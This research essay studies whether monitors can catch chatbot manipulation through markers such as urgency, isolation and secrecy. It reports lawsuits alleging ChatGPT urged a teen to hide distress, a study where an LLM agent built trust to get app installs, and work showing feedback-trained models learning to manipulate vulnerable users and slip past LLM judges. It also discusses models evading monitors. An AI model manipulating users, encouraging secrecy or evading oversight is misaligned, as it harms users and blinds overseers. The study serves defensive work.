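In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those the researchers flagged as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of such conversations also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers aren't sure why, but a change in who gives feedback could explain it. In another test, a model trained to select helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes selected the more disempowering one. A company that trains its chatbot on approval could therefore unintentionally increase this behaviour.

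### What the lawsuits allege

The most direct examples of isolation and secrecy are alleged in lawsuits against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued the company under consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with the chatbot and at times discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends.

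*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states also claim OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that the alleged aims included getting people to use ChatGPT for longer. The eight lawsuits are not independent investigations, however. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states coordinated, share counsel and filed complaints with large identical passages.

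The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to act like a friend so that young people treat it as a "confidant". It repeats allegations from an earlier private lawsuit over the death by suicide of a 16-year-old boy. The earlier lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT helped him hide his distress from people who might have stepped in. In one quoted exchange, he asked about concealment himself, but in another he wanted someone to notice and ChatGPT urged him not to let that happen.

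If the complaint quotes it fairly, the second exchange is very close to a demand for secrecy. A monitor could have flagged it for that reason, but a self-harm monitor would have had much stronger grounds to act on the conversation. We therefore can't tell from this case whether structural markers would add anything.

Florida's lawyers also cite simulations by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark. In 90% of the relevant tests, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month with no human contact. A monitor that looked only for chatbots steering people away from others might miss this, because the chatbots agreed with a plan to withdraw rather than proposing one. Isolation can also occur regardless of what the chatbot writes. In a survey that the complaint cites, 33% of adolescent users had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI instead of a person.

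Secrecy can also come from a product's design. The Florida Attorney General alleges that parents receive no alerts unless they have linked their account to their child's, that linked parents get them only in limited situations, and that parents can never ask to see what a child has told ChatGPT. If so, a teenager could keep every conversation private without ChatGPT suggesting it.

OpenAI has responded mainly by describing its safeguards. It told the eight states about its parental controls, break reminders and "industry-leading age-specific protections", and said that no system can be perfect. According to company figures reported by Levy, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and nearly nine in ten who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*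 reports that OpenAI responded to Florida by citing age prediction and tools for parents, and acknowledged that this work "will not bring a child back".

OpenAI gave the reply most relevant to isolation in June, when a group of states was already investigating it. The company said its safeguards direct minors and people in difficulty to "trusted human contacts", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Even if that is true of most conversations, the states' allegation could still be true of some.

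The complaints don't show how many such conversations there are, because lawyers pick the most damaging passages from cases that ended badly. They also don't show how often the same sentences appear in harmless conversations. A chatbot might reasonably tell a gay teenager, "You don't have to tell your parents until you're ready." If it writes that to thousands of teenagers who are fine, a monitor that flags the sentence will mostly raise false alarms. OpenAI could find out from its own logs, using a method like that of Sharma and colleagues. It would need to count the conversations in which ChatGPT advises a user to keep something from someone else, then have people judge whose interests the secrecy served in a random sample of them.

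## What a manipulator loses by avoiding the markers

A manipulator who knows that a monitor looks for deadlines can stop mentioning them. If fewer people then give in, the manipulator must risk detection or accept more failures. If just as many give in, the monitor has changed the messages but protected almost nobody. So a marker resists evasion only if dropping it makes the manipulation fail more often.

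### A costly marker and a free one

Suppose a manipulator makes 1,000 attempts, and 100 succeed if the attempts include a certain marker. A monitor stops half of the attempts that include the marker and none of the others.

| Marker | Victims if kept, no monitor | Victims if kept, with monitor | Victims if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to drop | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Free to drop, or nearly | 100 | 50 | 95 |

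If dropping the marker would lose the manipulator many victims, the manipulator does best to keep it, and the monitor halves the number of victims. If dropping it would lose very few, the manipulator does best to drop it. The number of victims then falls only from 100 to 95, and the monitor flags nothing, which its owner might mistake for evidence that there is no manipulation.

More generally, let *p*₁ be the share of attempts that succeed with the marker, *p*₀ the share that succeed without it, and *c* the share of marked attempts that the monitor stops. A manipulator who picks the better option succeeds at the rate

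max(*p*₁(1 − *c*), *p*₀)

Improving the monitor reduces only the number of victims a manipulator gets by keeping the useful marker. If the monitor stopped 80% of marked attempts, that number would be 20, so the manipulator would drop the marker and get 40 victims instead. Even a perfect detector of that marker couldn't reduce the number of victims below 40.

To estimate *p*₀ and *p*₁, researchers need to run the same manipulation with and without the marker. Akbulut and colleagues came close to doing this for manipulative cues in general. They found similar outcomes in policy discussions at cue rates of 30.3% and 8.8%, but they didn't vary the cues one at a time.

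### Phishing emails with and without urgency

Phishing tests offer better evidence on urgency, because an organisation can send different emails to thousands of people and count who responds. However, these tests have produced conflicting results.

The cleanest design is in *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks* (Wright, Jensen and colleagues, 2014). The researchers emailed more than 2,600 students a request to enter their login details on an invented university portal. According to a summary in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), they randomly assigned students to 64 conditions, one for each combination of six persuasion techniques used or left out. Each technique could therefore be compared with its absence while the others stayed balanced. Scarcity significantly raised the chance that a student responded, so a phisher who dropped it would have lost some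 victims. But liking had a larger effect, and a monitor can't practically flag every message that tries to be likeable.

A larger test suggested the opposite. In *Social Engineering and Organisational Dependencies in Phishing Attacks*, researchers sent one of five emails about a restaurant discount to each of about 56,000 staff at a multinational financial organisation. The email that stressed scarcity had a click rate of 7.8%, compared with 12.0% for one that invoked authority and 14.6% for one that mentioned what other staff were doing. Adding scarcity to that last email lowered its click rate to about 12.7%.

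This comparison is imperfect. The combined email left out a line saying that more than 100 colleagues had used the discount, which may have reduced its clicks. The version without scarcity also said that the offer ran until the end of the following week, so the test measured the effect of adding urgency to a mild deadline.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, found no effect of urgency. Over a year, they sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails, based on 31 templates, to about 1,300 employees of 20 companies. Weighted by the number of employee groups that received each template, the success rate was about 5.1% for urgent emails and 4.9% for the others. However, the templates differed in much more than urgency. The most successful, at 36%, was a notification that somebody had mentioned the recipient in a work tool, while an urgent warning about personal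 information on the dark web had no success.

Three other studies add to the disagreement:

- *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) found average susceptibility of 0.695 for emails with urgency cues and 0.529 for those without. That is a large gap, although the researchers tested it with a method meant for comparing the spread of scores, not their averages.
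- De Bona and Paci (2020), in *A real world study on employees' susceptibility to phishing attacks*, found that 191 employees of an Italian company were more vulnerable to urgency than to authority. Tóth and colleagues cite this study as evidence that both tactics have lost their power, which is hard to square with its abstract.
- *Creative Persuasion*, in which participants wrote the phishing emails themselves, found that deadlines did not predict whether an email worked.

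The results may be mixed partly because urgency attracts some readers and warns others. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people explained their reactions to phishing emails written by a language model. Of the comments that were either positive or negative about urgency, 52.4% were positive. A 48-hour deadline made the email more believable to one reader, while another asked, "Why must this be urgent?" In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), eight of 25 participants mentioned urgent wording, and six of them said it made them less likely to click. People can be wrong about what they would do, but if reactions are this divided, the average effect could easily be positive in one organisation and negative in another.

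Tóth and colleagues suggest that people have become used to urgent emails, but their data give this only limited support because every cue they tested lost effectiveness at a similar rate over the year. Familiarity also doesn't always protect people. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on one simulated phishing email made university staff 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next, and the effect was stronger when the two emails used similar cues.

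### Asking for speed and taking time away

An email that asks for a reply within 48 hours doesn't take any time away from the reader, who can ignore the deadline or phone the supposed sender. Experiments that do limit time have more consistent results. In *Email fraud* (2019), Jones, Towse and colleagues had 224 people judge whether emails were legitimate, and those asked to answer faster made more mistakes. Hydari and colleagues describe a field study of 133 university finance staff, in which people in workgroups under more time pressure were more likely to fall for simulated phishing.

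A manipulator who can deprive someone of time, for example by keeping them on the phone until they pay, may lose a lot by giving that up. A manipulator seems to lose much less by leaving out the word "urgent". The study of finance staff also suggests that a manipulator may not need to create any pressure if the target is already busy.

Phishing tests provide no such estimate for isolation or secrecy, which a sender rarely needs to get a click. The closest evidence for these two markers comes from an experiment on trust and from how scammers respond to banks.

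### Seven days of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model could build enough trust in a week to get people to do something. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant messaged two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, without knowing that one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other was a person from the researchers' university with six hours of training. Both followed an agenda based on scam playbooks, which relied on emotional support and regular contact.

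On the seventh day, the model and the human partner each tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, ten (46%) installed it for the model and four (18%) for the human partner. Participants also trusted the model more (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener".

This suggests that trust alone can produce compliance, much as Carter found that phone fraudsters could get victims to comply without alarming them. But participants gave up almost nothing by complying and had little reason to ask a relative about the request. They had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can stop replying.

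The model's advantage over the human partner (46% compliance against 18%) is less certain than it looks. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons that the researchers say were unrelated to the study. The human partners were not experienced scammers, and they recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app. Because the same 22 people received both requests, the significance of the difference depends on how many people complied with both. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all four people who complied with the human partner also complied with the model, but p = 0.07 if only three did.

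The main limitation for the cost-of-evasion test is that no version of the model added a deadline or asked for secrecy. The experiment suggests that *p*₀ can be well above zero for a small favour, but it can't show how much higher *p*₁ would have been. Both numbers could be very different for a request to move someone's savings.

### What scammers do when banks step in

*The Persuasive Phish* found that urgent elements became slightly more common over time in a collection of about 850 phishing emails (a correlation of 0.09). If scammers lost nothing by dropping urgency, they might be expected to have dropped it once banks and the police publicised it as a warning sign. They may have kept it because it still works, or because they copy old emails without checking what works.

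When banks add checks, scammers often add markers to get around them. In 2023, Bank of America was warning customers about suspicious transfers through the payment service Zelle. *Bank of America imposters renew Zelle scam, telling victims 'ignore fraud warnings'* (Koury, 2023) reported that impostors told victims to expect an alert and ignore it. One victim remembered the caller as friendly, calm and kind, but the caller's instruction still isolated the victim from the bank's advice.

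Banks also question customers about large withdrawals, and scammers prepare victims for the questions. AARP describes a 73-year-old woman in Boston who got a call supposedly from her bank's fraud division. The caller said she would need to "lie a little to the bank". ANZ's *Would I lie to you?* (2026) reports that scammers give victims cover stories and encourage distrust of the bank. Some customers have come into branches wearing headphones, through which a scammer told them what to say. A JPMorgan Chase executive quoted in WTOP's *‘I Don’t Trust Anyone at This Point’* (2025) says one of the most effective tactics is to tell customers that the bank is under investigation for fraud.

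These cases support the idea that a manipulator has to prepare a target for conversations with people who may object. Such coaching is easy to recognise. ANZ now warns customers that anyone who tells them to be dishonest with their bank is probably a scammer. A monitor could look for similar coaching in a chatbot's messages.

Scammers can also supply the second opinion themselves. ConsumerAffairs describes teams in which one person poses as a bank employee, another as a government investigator and a third as a courier, so several independent people appear to confirm the story. This could replace isolation, but it requires more staff and creates more chances for the stories to conflict. A monitor would then need to check who recommended the second adviser.

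None of these reports compares success rates before and after a warning, so they can't show how many victims a scammer loses by changing methods. They also come mostly from banks and their customers, so they would leave out scammers who avoided the bank's questions altogether.

### Models trained against a judge

A model could avoid the markers on purpose, but it would first need to work out that a monitor was reading its messages and roughly what the monitor looked for. Training could also remove the markers without the model planning anything. If developers have an LLM judge score replies during training and penalise the ones it flags, the model learns to write more replies that the judge passes, and some of those may pass only because the manipulation is harder to see.

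Developers would have to test for these two possibilities differently. A model that evades a monitor on purpose might write differently when it believes nobody is watching, so developers could compare its outputs with and without apparent monitoring, as long as it didn't recognise the test. A model that had lost its markers in training would write the same way in both cases, so developers would have to look at results, such as how often users end up with the harmful option in an experiment like that of Sabour and colleagues.

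In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, like the thumbs-up ratings in a chat app. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

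Williams and Carroll then tried further safety training and using LLM judges to filter out problematic replies during training. Both measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation. The experiment used 2024 models and simulated users, so it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it occurs in current commercial training.

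The cost-of-evasion test may help explain why the same measure could work in one setting and fail in another. If a model gets the same feedback with or without a false deadline, penalising false deadlines will remove them and leave the rest of the manipulation in place. If manipulation gets much worse feedback without the deadline, the penalty also reduces the reward for manipulating, and honest advice may become the better way to please users. Williams and Carroll weren't testing urgency, isolation or secrecy, so this is a prediction about the markers, not a finding.

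Training against a judge also makes that judge less useful as a monitor, because the model learns to write what the judge accepts. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping a second judge out of training and using it only for checks. If the judge used in training can't distinguish false deadlines from real ones, the model may also learn to leave out both, including advice to call an ambulance immediately.

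### Slower and gentler manipulation

A monitor that never catches a manipulator might still help by forcing the manipulator to work more slowly. A longer scam gives the victim's friends, family and bank more chances to notice. Beth Hyland's financial adviser, for example, stepped in before she could send more money. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 3% chance each day that somebody stops the scam. Someone would stop a seven-day scam 19% of the time and a 60-day scam 84%.

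Gentler manipulation may also do less damage when it succeeds. A person who loses money to a false friend has at least not spent weeks afraid of arrest. If the manipulator really leaves people free to wait, ask around and talk, those who do so have a chance to escape.

But the 3% may not stay constant. Romance-baiting scammers use the extra weeks to build trust, so a victim may reject a relative's warning on day 50 that they would have heeded on day 5. Victims may also send more money to someone they have come to love, so a slow scam that succeeds could do more harm than a fast one.

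Working slowly is also harder for human scammers than for language models. Friendly conversation already seems to take up most of a scam gang's staff, so a gang that doubled the length of its conversations would need many more workers or would reach fewer targets. A language model can hold many conversations at once without tiring. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in interviews that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model, but the researchers expected falling prices to change that.

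A manipulative chatbot loses almost nothing by waiting if the user already talks to it every day. Forcing it to stop setting deadlines might therefore delay the harm without making the manipulation much harder. The user would benefit mainly from having more time to talk to other people, and someone who confides only in the chatbot might not use that time.
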